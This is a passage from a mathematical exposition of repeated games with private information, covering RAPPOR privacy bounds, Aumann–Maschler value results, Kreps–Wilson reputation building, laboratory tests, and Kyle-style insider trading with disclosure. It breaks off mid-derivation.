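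RAPPOR randomises twice. The browser first converts the value it has to report, such as the address of the user's home page, into a row of 128 bits, at most two of which are 1. It then sets each bit to 1 with probability f/2, sets it to 0 with probability f/2, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The browser stores this noisy row and uses it in place of the true one for as long as the value stays the same. Erlingsson and colleagues call this the *permanent randomised response*. For every report, the browser randomises again, sending a 1 with probability 0.75 where the stored bit is 1 and with probability 0.5 where it is 0.

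Someone who collected reports from one browser for ever could work out the stored row, but not the true one. If each value sets h bits to 1, the likelihood ratio between two values can never exceed

K = [(1 − f/2) / (f/2)]^(2h)

For home pages, Google set f to 0.75 and h to 2. With these settings, one report can change the odds between two home pages by a factor of at most 1.7, and any number of reports can change them by at most 7.7.

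The second draw adds noise that makes it harder to track a user by linking their reports. A browser that sent its stored row unchanged every day would be easy to recognise, even if nobody could tell which home page the row stood for. The noise also gives stronger protection against somebody who sees only one report.

With about 14 million browsers reporting each day, Google could still estimate how common a home page was if more than 0.1% of them used it. The analysis found 31 unexpected home pages, and malicious software may have set some of them.

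Erlingsson and colleagues warn that the limit applies only if the user's value stays the same and the user takes part once. A user with two devices gives the collector two independent draws, which raises the largest possible change in the odds from a factor of 7.7 to about 60. A user who reported their age in days would make a new draw every day about a single fact, their date of birth.

### How far a belief can move

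A hider can lean more in some rounds than in others and base its mixtures on earlier play, rather than repeating one mixture or one draw. To find the most that any such strategy can earn, Renault starts from the fact that posteriors average to the prior. In a repeated game this holds in every round, so the observer's expected next belief is always its present belief. A random sequence with this property is a *martingale*.

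This is consistent with the steady growth of the log-odds, because we calculated that growth for a given type. With mixtures of 0.6 and 0.4, the patrol's belief in the north type is 0.6 after one northbound boat. If the buyer is in the north, the next boat raises this belief on average to 0.615. If the buyer is in the south, the next boat lowers it on average to 0.577. The patrol doesn't know where the buyer is, so its expected belief after the next boat is the average of these two figures, weighted by 0.6 and 0.4, which is 0.6.

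The martingale property limits how much a belief can move over a whole game. Let μ(t) be the observer's belief in one type after t rounds, and let p be the prior. In a martingale, the expected square of each change equals the rise in the expected square of the belief:

E[(μ(t+1) − μ(t))²] = E[μ(t+1)²] − E[μ(t)²]

Adding this up over T rounds cancels the intermediate terms and leaves E[μ(T)²] − p². A probability is at most 1, so its square is never larger than the probability itself, and E[μ(T)²] is at most E[μ(T)] = p. The expected squared changes therefore add up to at most p − p² = p(1 − p), however long the game lasts.

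If the observer's prior is even, the expected squared changes in their belief can add up to at most 1/4. Revealing everything in one round uses all of this, because the belief jumps by 1/2 and (1/2)² = 1/4. The hider could also use it all by moving the belief by 1/20 in each of 100 rounds, since 100 × (1/20)² = 1/4. The belief then moves ten times as far in total, but only a tenth as far in any one round. In general, if the prior probability is p and the game lasts T rounds, the average movement per round is at most √(p(1 − p)/T) by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, so making the game four times as long halves this limit.

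### From belief to payoff

A second lemma in Renault's survey links the movement of the belief to the hider's use of its secret. Let μ(θ) be the observer's current belief in type θ, and let

β̄(a) = Σ over θ of μ(θ) · β(a | θ)

be the overall probability of action a. If every type used the average mixture β̄, the hider would be ignoring its secret. The distance between a type's own mixture and β̄ therefore measures how much that type uses the secret. By Bayes' rule,

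β̄(a) · |μ(θ | a) − μ(θ)| = μ(θ) · |β(a | θ) − β̄(a)|

Adding this up over all actions and types gives the expected movement of the belief on the left and the expected distance between the type's mixture and the average mixture on the right. The observer's belief therefore moves exactly as much as the hider uses its secret. In the example with 0.6 and 0.4 and an even prior, the average mixture puts 0.5 on each port. Each type's mixture differs from it by 0.1 at each port, or 0.2 in total. One boat moves the belief in each type by 0.1, which also adds up to 0.2.

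Now suppose the observer knows the hider's strategy. In each round it plays the mixture that would be optimal if the hider were ignoring its secret, given the current belief. A hider that really did ignore the secret would earn at most u(μ), the value of the average matrix at that belief. Deviating from the average mixture can add at most M for each unit of distance, where M is the largest payoff in the matrices, ignoring signs. In each round, therefore,

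expected payoff ≤ E[u(μ)] + M · (expected movement of the belief)

Beliefs average to the prior, so E[u(μ)] is at most cav u(p), the best average of u that any spread of beliefs can give. With two equally likely types, the belief in each type moves by at most 1/(2√T) a round on average, so both together move by at most 1/√T. This gives

hider's average payoff over T rounds ≤ cav u(p) + M / √T

For other priors, M is multiplied by the sum of √(p(θ)(1 − p(θ))) over the types. In the three-column game, M is 4 and cav u is 1 at even odds, so the hider can average at most 1.4 a round over 100 rounds and 1.04 over 10,000.

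As we saw earlier, a hider can secure cav u(p) in a game of any length. Any extra it can secure shrinks to zero as the game gets longer. This completes the proof of Aumann and Maschler's theorem that the long-run value of the game is cav u(p).

The bound is loose for short games. Over five nights it limits the smuggler to 0.70 a night, but the best plan earns only about 0.31.

### When small leaks pay

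A hider's total gain over the long-run value is at most M√T in the even two-type case. For some hiders this gain can grow in proportion to √T, while for others it soon reaches a fixed limit. Sandomirskiy (2015), in *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values*, explains the difference for games in which a hider that ignores its secret earns 0 whatever the observer believes. In these games, everything the hider earns comes from the secret.

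Shmuel Zamir found the first game with square-root growth in 1971:

| | Type a, Left | Type a, Right | Type b, Left | Type b, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Bottom | −3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

Suppose the types are equally likely, type a plays Top with probability 0.5 + e, and type b plays it with probability 0.5 − e. The hider then earns e in that round, whichever column the observer picks. The observer's expected log-odds on the true type grow in proportion to the square of e, so for the same loss of secrecy the hider earns more by using a small e over many rounds than a large e over a few. With e = 0.025 for 100 rounds, and slight adjustments to its mixtures as the observer's belief changes, the hider earns about 2.5 and raises the expected log-odds by about 0.5. With e = 0.0025 for 10,000 rounds, it reveals about as much and earns about 25.

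In another game, a case of one that Victor Domansky and Victoria Kreps solved in 1994, the hider can't do this:

| | Type a, Left | Type a, Right | Type b, Left | Type b, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

However long the game is, the hider maximises their total payoff by playing Top as type a and Bottom as type b, which reveals the type immediately. If the two types are equally likely, the hider earns 1/2 in the first round and nothing afterwards.

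Sandomirskiy traces the difference to how the observer's best reply depends on its belief when the hider ignores its secret. In Zamir's game, the observer should play Left with probability (2 − μ)/4, where μ is the probability it assigns to type a, so every small change in belief changes the best reply. In the second game, it should play Right if type a is likelier and Left if type b is, so a small change in belief usually leaves the best reply the same. Sandomirskiy proved that the hider's total gain stays below a fixed limit if the observer has an optimal rule that uses only finitely many replies. If the optimal reply is unique and changes with the belief over some range, the gain grows with √T.

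The same difference appears in a model of a stock market. An insider knows whether a share is worth 0 or 1, and the other trader doesn't. In each round, both traders name a price, and whoever names the higher price buys a share from the other at that price. If prices can take any value, the insider can profit from tiny price changes, and total profit grows with √T. If there is a smallest coin, even the smallest price change reveals substantial information, and total profit has a limit.

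### An observer that does not know the mixtures

The proof of the ceiling assumes that the observer knows the hider's mixtures and so can calculate its belief. The observer can hold the hider to the same long-run value without knowing them. One way is to divide the game into blocks of T rounds, play an optimal strategy for the T-round game in each block, and forget everything when the block ends. With blocks of five nights, the patrol holds the smuggler to about 0.31 a night, and longer blocks bring this closer to 1/4.

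Kohlberg constructed a single strategy that does this in the infinitely repeated game in *Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information* (1975). It relies on a theorem that Blackwell proved in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956) for games in which each round's payoff is a list of numbers instead of a single number.

Although the observer doesn't see the payments, it can work out after each round what it would have paid if the hider were type a, and what it would have paid if the hider were type b. It keeps a running average for each type and sets a limit l(θ) on each average, chosen so that

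Σ over θ of p(θ) · l(θ) = cav u(p), and Σ over θ of q(θ) · l(θ) ≥ u(q) for every belief q

With two types, we can find the limits by drawing a straight line that touches the graph of cav u at the prior and never goes below it. The limits are the line's heights at its two ends.

While both averages are within their limits, the observer can play anything. When one or both are too high, it calculates each type's share of the total excess, treats these shares as its beliefs about the type, and plays the optimal mixture for the resulting average matrix. By the second condition above, the next payments, weighted by the same shares, will on average be within the limits, so the averages tend to come back down. Blackwell's theorem implies that after T rounds the expected excess is at most 2M/√T, where M is now the greatest length of a round's payment vector.

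For the patrol, both limits are 1/4. Its average for the north type is the share of nights on which the boat went north while the patrol guarded the south, and its average for the south type is the share on which the boat went south while the patrol guarded the north. If only the north type's average is above 1/4, the patrol guards the north. If both are above 1/4, it guards the north with a probability equal to the north type's excess divided by the sum of the two excesses. The patrol never needs to estimate where the buyer is.

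Here M is 1, so a smuggler of either type earns at most 1/4 + 2/√T a night, whatever mixtures it uses. In the three-column game M is 4, and the bound exceeds the long-run value by 0.8 over 100 rounds and by 0.08 over 10,000. This margin is twice the one we found for an observer that knows the mixtures, and it also shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

### Payoffs that do not add up round by round

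Kohlberg's strategy requires payoffs that the observer can add up after each round. In the earlier example by Castellon Koltun and colleagues, where no single observer strategy works against every hider, the payoff depends only on the overall pattern of an endless game. The hider is equally likely to be type a or type b, and the players take turns choosing Left or Right forever. If the observer chooses Left infinitely often, the hider gets −1 as type a and 2 as type b. If the observer eventually stops choosing Left but the hider chooses it infinitely often, the hider gets −2 as type a and 1 as type b. Otherwise the hider gets 0.

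An observer that knows the hider's strategy can limit the hider's average payoff to about 1/4, the value of cav u at even odds. But if the observer has to choose a strategy first, the hider can respond to that strategy and get almost 1/2. Type a always chooses Right. Type b also chooses Right until it can predict almost with certainty, from the observer's strategy and the play so far, whether the observer will keep returning to Left. If the observer will, type b stays with Right and gets 2, while type a gets −1. If not, type b switches to Left for good and gets 1, while type a gets 0. The average payoff across the two types is 1/2 in both cases.

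This game has no value, because the hider can guarantee itself less than the observer can hold it to. The gap remains in a version that treats playing Left only rarely as not playing it.

### When interests are not opposed

Games that are not zero-sum usually have no single value, but we can still ask how often a hider needs to reveal information. Pęski (2008), in *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side*, studied games with two types in which the observer knows its own payoffs and both players discount the future equally. If the players are patient enough and the possible payoffs vary enough, then for any Nash equilibrium there is an equilibrium in which the hider reveals information in only a limited number of rounds and the payoffs are as close as we like to the original ones. These rounds need not come at the start.

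Pęski points out that this is hard to prove from the martingale property, even though a belief that eventually settles can make only finitely many large moves, and that the intuition fails for players who do not discount the future. Aumann and Hart had found equilibrium payoffs in such games that no strategy with a limited number of revelations can approximate. *Nonzero-Sum Two-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Hart, 1985) had already described all the equilibria of games without discounting as sequences of messages in which the players pass on information and coordinate what to do next.

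### Observers who play only once

The observer in the proof of the ceiling considers only the current round's payoff, so it should make no difference if a new observer takes over each round, provided each one sees all the earlier actions. Waizmann (2022), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players*, proved that a patient hider's long-run payoff is still cav u(p) in this case. Waizmann acknowledges that Jean-Pierre Beaud and Sylvain Sorin had studied the same question in 2000.

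The result also holds approximately for a hider that discounts the future slightly. If the current round counts for a share λ of the total payoff, and each later round counts for 1 − λ times as much as the one before, then √(λ/(2 − λ)) replaces 1/√T in the ceiling. For λ = 1%, this term is about 0.07, so the smuggler can earn at most about 0.32 a night.

The hider can do much better if observers have to give up some payoff to see its actions. Suppose the patrol can either guard a port and learn nothing about where the boat went, or follow the boat, which lowers its payoff by 2. A patrol that serves for years follows the boat now and then, and holds the smuggler to a long-run average payoff of 1/4. But if each patrol serves for only one night, none of them follows the boat, because only later patrols would benefit. The smuggler can then sail straight to the buyer every night without revealing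 anything, and gets a payoff of 1/2.

The smuggler's earnings also depend on what each patrol knows about earlier ones. Suppose each patrol finds a log that records, for every earlier night, whether the patrol and the boat were at the same port. If the patrol also knows which port each earlier patrol guarded, it can work out where the boats went, and the smuggler earns 1/4. If it doesn't, there is an equilibrium in which every patrol tosses a coin to choose a port and the smuggler always sails to the buyer. The log then records a meeting on about half the nights wherever the buyer is, so it doesn't reveal the buyer's port, and the smuggler earns 1/2 a night.

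## Keeping up a false reputation

The smuggler only needs the patrol to stay unsure, but other hiders want the observer to believe something false. A firm that can't afford a price war may want its rivals to think it enjoys price wars, and a borrower who plans to default wants lenders to think he is honest. Like the poker bluffer, these hiders imitate another type, but they have to keep doing so for as long as new observers arrive.

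### The chain-store game

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, studied this problem with a game that the economist Reinhard Selten had devised. An incumbent firm operates in several markets. In each market, one possible rival decides whether to enter, and the rivals decide one after another, knowing what happened to those before them. If a rival enters, the incumbent either fights, for example by cutting prices, or concedes and shares the market. The payoffs in each market are:

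| | Entrant | Weak incumbent | Strong incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | a | a |
| Entrant enters, incumbent concedes | b | 0 | −1 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | b − 1 | −1 | 0 |

Here a is greater than 1 and b lies between 0 and 1. If an entrant expects a fight with probability f, entering earns it b − f on average, so it enters when f is below b.

Selten had shown that an incumbent known to be weak cannot deter anybody. It won't fight the last entrant, because there are no later entrants to deter. The last entrant therefore comes in whatever happened before, so fighting the second-to-last entrant is pointless too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier market. Selten called this a paradox, because it seems obvious that a firm with many markets would fight early to discourage later rivals. Kreps and Wilson found that a weak incumbent does fight early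 if the entrants think there is a small chance that it is strong.

### Fighting just often enough

Let n be the number of entrants left, including the one now deciding, and let μ be the probability they assign to the incumbent being strong. A strong incumbent always fights. When n = 1, a weak incumbent always concedes, so the last entrant stays out if μ > b and enters if μ < b.

Suppose two entrants are left, μ is below b, and the first of them enters. If a weak incumbent never fought here, a fight would prove that the incumbent was strong and keep the last entrant out, so a weak incumbent would want to fight. If it always fought, a fight would not change the belief and the last entrant would enter anyway, so a weak incumbent would not want to fight. The weak incumbent therefore fights with the probability that makes a fight raise the belief to exactly b, where the last entrant is indifferent.

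With more entrants left, the same reasoning gives the target b^(n−1). If a weak incumbent fights with probability x, Bayes' rule requires

μ / (μ + (1 − μ)x) = b^(n−1)

and so

x = μ(1 − b^(n−1)) / [(1 − μ) b^(n−1)]

The targets are powers of b because each one is b times the next. When the weak incumbent fights at this rate, an entrant expects a fight with probability μ + (1 − μ)x = μ / b^(n−1). The entrant is indifferent when this equals b, which means μ = b^n. If the belief is at b^(n−1) or higher, a weak incumbent fights for certain, so a fight does not change the belief.

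The weak incumbent must also be willing to randomise. An entrant who is exactly indifferent stays out with probability 1/a, so fighting loses the incumbent 1 now but gains it an average of a × 1/a = 1 in the next market. The total is 0, the same as from conceding, which brings 0 now and 0 later.

Take b = 1/2, three entrants left and a belief of 1/10. The target is 1/4, so a weak incumbent fights with probability (1/10 × 3/4) / (9/10 × 1/4) = 1/3. If every entrant comes in and the incumbent fights each time, the game goes as follows:

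| Entrants left | Belief before | Weak incumbent fights | Chance of a fight | Belief after a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/10 | 1/3 | 2/5 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

The first entrant enters because the chance of a fight is 2/5, below the 1/2 at which it would be indifferent. The other two are indifferent. A strong incumbent always fights the first two entrants if they both enter, while a weak one fights both only one time in nine, so two fights raise the odds that the incumbent is strong from 1:9 to even. If the second entrant stays out, nobody learns anything and the belief that the incumbent is strong stays at 1/4, which is too low to deter the last entrant.

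With four entrants left and the same belief of 1/10, a weak incumbent would fight with probability 7/9. The entrant would then expect a fight with probability 4/5 and stay out. With five or more left, a weak incumbent would fight for certain, so the early entrants all stay out and the incumbent collects a in each market without fighting. The weak incumbent gives up nothing for its reputation until the last few markets, whereas the smuggler gives up half of his earnings to stay hidden.

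Entrants stay out if they think the incumbent is likely enough to be strong. The probability needed to deter them halves with each extra market left to play, so a tiny one is enough in a long game. If there are a hundred entrants and they think there is one chance in a thousand that the incumbent is strong, the first 91 stay out.

### One concession ends the pretence

Since a strong incumbent always fights, a concession proves that the incumbent is weak. The entrants' belief that the incumbent is strong drops to 0 and, by Bayes' rule, stays there. Selten's argument then applies to the rest of the game, so every later entrant comes in and the incumbent earns nothing.

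In the early markets, even a weak incumbent would fight for certain, so a concession is an off-path action. Kreps and Wilson assume that the entrants take it as proof of weakness. A smaller drop in their belief that the incumbent is strong would also sustain the equilibrium, provided it is large enough to make fighting better than conceding for a weak incumbent.

Other assumptions about what entrants infer from a fight produce odd equilibria. Suppose there are two entrants, b is 1/2 and the prior probability that the incumbent is strong is 2/3. In one equilibrium, the first entrant comes in and both types concede, because the last entrant would take a fight as a sign of weakness and come in. Kreps and Wilson exclude such cases by requiring that fighting never makes the incumbent look weaker than conceding. With this condition, the equilibrium path is unique unless the prior equals a power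 of b.

A weak incumbent keeps up its reputation only if it cares enough about later markets. If each market counts for less than 1/(a + 1) of the one before, it concedes to the first entrant, because it would lose more from one fight than it would gain by deterring every later entrant. Paul Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that a similar equilibrium exists even when every entrant knows that the incumbent is weak but isn't sure that the others know it.

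The observer may have a secret too. Kreps and Wilson consider one entrant who faces the incumbent in every round and may be of a type that profits from entering even if the incumbent fights. A weak entrant then has a reputation to protect as well. When both sides are weak, each holds out at a loss, giving in with a small probability in each round, until one does.

### Mistakes and lost cheques

Observers often can't be sure what the hider did. A lender who doesn't receive a payment may be dealing with a dishonest borrower, a forgetful one or an unreliable postal service. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, modelled a borrower whose actions occasionally misfire. Suppose 5% of intended payments fail by accident, and dishonest borrowers intend to default one time in five. If lenders are 90% sure that a borrower is honest, a missed payment lowers their belief to about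 two-thirds. Without accidents, it would drop to zero.

Errors therefore make a reputation more robust to one bad action. Over a long enough time, however, they can have the opposite effect.

### Reputations under noise

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, studied a long-lived player who faces a new observer in each round. We can read their example as a restaurant that makes a high or a low effort each night, while the customer, without seeing this, orders the expensive or the cheap meal. The restaurant's payoff comes first:

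| | Expensive meal | Cheap meal |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low effort earns the restaurant 1 more than high effort, whatever the customer orders. The customer should order the expensive meal if the chance of high effort is above one half. If the game is played once and everybody knows the payoffs, the only equilibrium is low effort and the cheap meal.

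The restaurant has two possible types. A *committed* restaurant always makes a high effort, and an *ordinary* one does whatever earns it most. Each customer sees all earlier orders and reviews, but never the effort. Let a review be good with probability 0.8 after high effort and 0.2 after low effort. (Cripps and colleagues leave these numbers open.)

Their theorem has three conditions:

- Every signal is possible after every action, which is known as *full support*. In the example, either effort can lead to a good or a bad review.
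- The observers could work out any fixed action or mixture of the hider from the long-run frequencies of the signals. This is *identification*. In the example it only requires that the two efforts produce good reviews at different rates.
- The observer has a single best reply to the behaviour of the committed type, and that behaviour is not part of an equilibrium of the one-round game. High effort meets this condition, because an ordinary restaurant would rather make a low effort when the customer orders the expensive meal.

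Under these conditions, in every equilibrium, if the restaurant is ordinary, the customers' belief that it is committed falls to zero with probability 1.

### Why the imitation cannot last

The simplest case is an equilibrium in which behaviour depends only on the customers' current belief. If customers are sure that an ordinary restaurant will make a high effort tonight, they expect good reviews at the same rate from both types, so tonight's review won't change their belief or tomorrow's orders. An ordinary restaurant then has no reason to make the effort. It must therefore make a low effort with some probability every night, and the reviews keep revealing information about its type.

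Noisy reviews make this slow. If an ordinary restaurant makes little effort one night in ten, it gets good reviews 74% of the time instead of 80%. If we start from even odds and add up log-odds as we did for the smuggler's boats, the expected evidence that it is ordinary reaches 100 to 1 after about 440 nights. If customers could see the effort, the first lapse would expose the restaurant, after ten nights on average. If it lapsed only one night in a hundred, reaching 100 to 1 from reviews alone would take about 41,000 nights.

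A restaurant could in principle hide its type forever by lapsing less and less often. If its chance of making a low effort on night t were 1/t, it would lapse infinitely many times, but the total evidence from its reviews would stay finite, and customers would never become certain of its type. Cripps and colleagues prove that this cannot happen in equilibrium, because the restaurant would want to lapse more often.

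Let μ be the belief that the restaurant is committed. By Bayes' rule, a review y changes it by

μ(1 − μ) · [Pr(y | committed) − Pr(y | ordinary)] / Pr(y)

Because the belief is a martingale, it eventually settles down. If it settled between 0 and 1, its changes would shrink to nothing, so the two types would have to produce each review with almost the same probability. By identification, customers would then expect almost the same effort from both types and order the expensive meal whatever the latest review was. The restaurant sees the same reviews and can work this out. One night of low effort would gain it 1 and barely affect its reputation, so it would make a low effort, and the customers' expectation would be wrong. This can't happen in equilibrium, so the belief can't settle between 0 and 1. It can't settle at 1 either when the restaurant is ordinary, so it must settle at 0.

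Full support is essential to the argument. If customers could see the effort, an ordinary restaurant could keep a false reputation for ever. Any low effort would reveal its type, and customers would order the cheap meal from then on. The restaurant would compare a payoff of 2 every night with 3 once and 1 afterwards, and would keep making the effort if each night counted for at least half as much as the one before. The secret would survive because the restaurant would never make the low effort that reveals it. When customers see only a noisy signal of effort, a single lapse no longer brings this heavy punishment, so the restaurant no longer has a reason to avoid every lapse.

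Identification also matters, because if good reviews were equally common after high and low effort, the type would stay hidden whatever the restaurant did.

The theorem also covers actions that observers see perfectly, provided the committed type itself randomises. Suppose customers can see the effort, and a committed restaurant makes a high effort on 75% of nights. Customers then can't identify an ordinary restaurant from a single low effort, so it can add a few extra ones. If it makes a low effort on 30% of nights instead of 25%, the difference in frequency eventually gives it away, but customers need about 720 nights on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 that it is ordinary.

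### The exception at even odds

The third condition fails if the committed type exerts high effort exactly half the time. Customers are then indifferent between the two meals, so their orders can depend on the last review. This can give an ordinary restaurant a reason to keep randomising its effort in the same way forever.

Suppose each night counts for 0.9 of the one before. A low effort earns the restaurant 1 more tonight. A high effort raises the chance of a good review by 0.6, and an order for the expensive meal tomorrow is worth 2 more than one for the cheap meal. The restaurant is indifferent if

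0.9 × 0.6 × 2 × (difference in tomorrow's chance of an expensive order) = 1

This gives a difference of about 0.93. For example, customers could always order the expensive meal after a good review and order it 7% of the time after a bad one. The restaurant's strategy is then non-revealing.

The exception disappears if the committed type makes a high effort even slightly more than half the time, because customers then strictly prefer the expensive meal and the theorem applies. This type is the most profitable to imitate, since a restaurant that could keep imitating it would earn almost 2.5 a night instead of 2.

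### A temporary reputation can still pay

An earlier result by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine seems to contradict the theorem. They proved that if there is some chance that the restaurant is committed, a sufficiently patient ordinary restaurant earns close to 2 a night on average in every equilibrium. With our review probabilities, the most it could earn if everybody knew it was ordinary is about 1.67.

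Both results can hold because Fudenberg and Levine fix the prior and then make the restaurant patient enough for the years of good reputation to dominate its payoff, while Cripps and colleagues fix the restaurant's patience and look far enough ahead for the belief to have become very small. An ordinary restaurant can therefore start with a long run of expensive orders and end with low effort and cheap meals every night. The late decline hardly affects its payoff as judged on the first night, but customers who arrive late see little of the good behaviour.

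The result also holds when the same customers return every night. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004) extends the theorem to a single long-lived observer whose beliefs the hider cannot work out. The hider no longer knows exactly when a lapse is safe, but whenever the observer acts as if convinced, the hider eventually becomes confident of it. The paper also proves that one rate of disappearance holds for all equilibria, so the hider can't postpone discovery indefinitely by choosing a better equilibrium. The reasoning depends on discounting, because a hider who values distant rounds as much as the present one may still care about the small changes in belief that a lapse causes.

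### Types that change

The theorem assumes that the type is drawn at random once, at the start. Cripps and colleagues took their result as a reason to drop this assumption in models of long-run reputation, and pointed to earlier models in which the type can change over time.

Suppose that the restaurant secretly changes hands with probability 2% each night, and that half of new owners are committed. However bad the reviews have been, customers always think there is at least a 1% chance that the current owner is committed. If they expect ordinary owners to make little effort, each good review multiplies the odds by 4, so four in a row raise the belief from 1% to above 70%. An ordinary owner can therefore always rebuild a reputation, and has a reason to try. Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012) analyse this effect in *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations*.

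The possibility that the owner has changed unnoticed doesn't protect any particular owner's secret for longer. Customers still learn what an owner who stays is like, but they can never be sure that the same owner is still there.

### Borrowers and lenders in the laboratory

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested the theory of imitation with a lending game. One borrower met eight lenders in turn, and each lender knew how the borrower had treated the earlier ones. In the sessions where 33% of borrowers were honest, a lender earned 10 for refusing a loan, 40 if the borrower repaid and −100 if the borrower defaulted. Dishonest borrowers earned 10 without a loan, 60 for repaying and 150 for defaulting, while honest borrowers had payoffs that made repaying the best choice. The share of honest borrowers was 10% in other sessions and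 zero in a later set.

The theory works as in the chain-store game, with repaying in place of fighting. A lender breaks even if the chance of repayment is 11/14, so the target beliefs are powers of 11/14. With 33% honest borrowers, a dishonest one should behave as follows:

| Loan | 1 to 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of repaying | 1 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0 |

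After many repetitions, the subjects roughly followed this pattern, with dishonest borrowers repaying early loans and defaulting more often towards the end. But they repaid more often, and for longer, than the theory predicts. According to Schmidt, lenders often lent about as frequently as the theory predicts, although they occasionally lent to borrowers who had already defaulted.

Camerer and Weigelt suggested that lenders came to the laboratory already believing that about 17% of borrowers with dishonest payoffs would behave honestly anyway. In the sessions with 33% honest borrowers, this *homemade prior* raises the lenders' starting belief to 44% and moves the first default from the fourth loan to the fifth. Camerer and Weigelt estimated about the same homemade prior in the sessions with 10% honest borrowers and in those with none. Schmidt points out, however, that each estimate rests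 on a small part of the data, the first round in which defaults became common.

Schmidt refitted the data using every round and allowing for some random moves. Subjects evidently needed time to learn the game. In the sessions without honest borrowers, the estimated share of random moves in the most flexible model fell from 45% in the first third of the experiment to 17% in the last third. The standard equilibrium, which predicts no lending in these sessions, fitted no better than a model in which every move is random. Adding homemade priors improved the fit a great deal, but the size of the adjustment varied between experimental designs.

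Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, got results similar to Camerer and Weigelt's when they used the same payoffs. They then reduced what a dishonest borrower earned by defaulting. In theory, each player's odds depend on the other's payoffs, so dishonest borrowers should have repaid as often as before. Lenders should have lent less often, because when defaulting is less tempting, a smaller chance of further loans is enough to keep a borrower indifferent between repaying and defaulting. Both predictions failed, and no homemade prior of the kind Camerer and Weigelt proposed could explain the results. Ochs and Neral also used six rounds and kept the same lender throughout, unlike Camerer and Weigelt, but these changes can't explain the difference between their own two treatments.

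Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, had subjects play the chain-store game, with eight different entrants for each incumbent. A weak incumbent earned 160 by conceding to an entrant and 70 by fighting. Weak incumbents often fought all the early entrants, as Kreps and Wilson's model predicts, but they did so even when the experimenters had included no strong incumbents. Other predictions of the model failed.

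Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, used the same payoffs to compare games with four and eight entrants. The entrants knew that one in three incumbents was strong. Weak incumbents should concede sooner in the shorter game, where there are fewer later entrants to deter, but they fought equally often in both games early on. They fought too rarely against early entrants and too often against late ones, when a reputation was worth little. As the theory predicts, entrants were significantly more likely to enter if they had seen the incumbent back down.

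## Adding noise to trades that must be disclosed

So far the secret has been one of a few types, and the hider has chosen between a few actions. A company director who knows what the firm's shares are really worth has a secret that could be almost any number, and she can buy or sell almost any quantity. In the United States, officers, directors and large shareholders must report trades in their firm's stock to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the public can see the reports as soon as they arrive (Gong and Liu, 2011, *Inside Trading, Public Disclosure and Imperfect Competition*). In 2002 the SEC cut the reporting deadline to two business days.

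### Trading without disclosure

The standard model comes from Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985). An insider (the hider) knows F, a share's value minus what everybody else expects it to be. F is her type, and it is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σF². *Noise traders* buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the value, and their net order u is normal with mean 0 and variance σu². A market maker (the observer) sees only the total order x + u, where x is the insider's order, and fills it at the share's expected value given that total.

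Let σF be $10 and σu be 1,000 shares. In equilibrium the insider buys σu/σF = 100 shares for every dollar the share is undervalued, and sells at the same rate if it is overvalued. The market maker raises the price by σF/(2σu), or half a cent, for each share in the total order. If the share is worth $12 more than expected, the insider buys 1,200 shares, pushes the price up by $6 on average and earns an average of $7,200. Her average profit over all possible share values is ½σFσu, or $5,000. The market maker's uncertainty about the value, measured as a variance, falls by half.

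The insider doesn't randomise here because only one order size x maximises her expected profit, x(F − λx), where λ is the price rise per share. The noise traders hide her order at no cost to her.

### Why an exact trade fails

In *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (Huddart, Hughes and Levine, 2001), an insider trades in several rounds and must publish her order after each one. If she always buys 100 shares for each dollar by which the share is underpriced, a published order for 1,200 tells the market maker that it is underpriced by $12, and she has no private information left to trade on.

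A rule like this can't be part of an equilibrium, because she would break it. Suppose the market maker expects her to buy 100 shares per dollar, and she buys 1,100 instead, which costs her only $50 in the first round. The market maker concludes that the share is worth $11 more and that she has no secret left, so it will fill any order in the next round at that price. She can then buy as many shares as she likes and earn $1 on each. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Mandatory Disclosure in Oligopolistic Market Making*, point out that the same problem arises with any rule that lets the market work out the value exactly from the trade.

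She must therefore leave some doubt after she publishes, so she adds a random number of shares to her order. With normally distributed noise, she could place any order whatever the value is, so no published trade rules a value out. However, the likelihood ratio has no upper limit, so a very large order can still be strong evidence.

### One order and two price changes

Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Kyle Meets Friedman*, set out a general model that includes both earlier ones. We start with the case in which the insider knows F from the beginning. In round n, the order, the price at which it trades and the price after disclosure are

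x(n) = β(n) · (F − P\*(n−1)) + z(n)

P(n) = P\*(n−1) + λ(n) · (x(n) + u(n))

P\*(n) = P\*(n−1) + γ(n) · x(n)

We measure prices relative to the market's original expectation, so P\*(0) = 0. The insider trades β(n) shares for each dollar of difference between the value and the market's current belief, plus z(n), a private normal draw with mean 0. The market maker adjusts the price when it sees the total order and again when it learns the insider's part. The second adjustment replaces the first because the noise traders' order contains no information about the value.

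As in the poker game, she will randomise only if she is indifferent between the orders she might draw. Let D be the gap before she trades. Suppose her expected profit in later rounds is α times the square of the gap that remains. An order of x shares then earns her, on average,

x(D − λx) + α(D − γx)² = αD² + (1 − 2αγ)Dx + (αγ² − λ)x²

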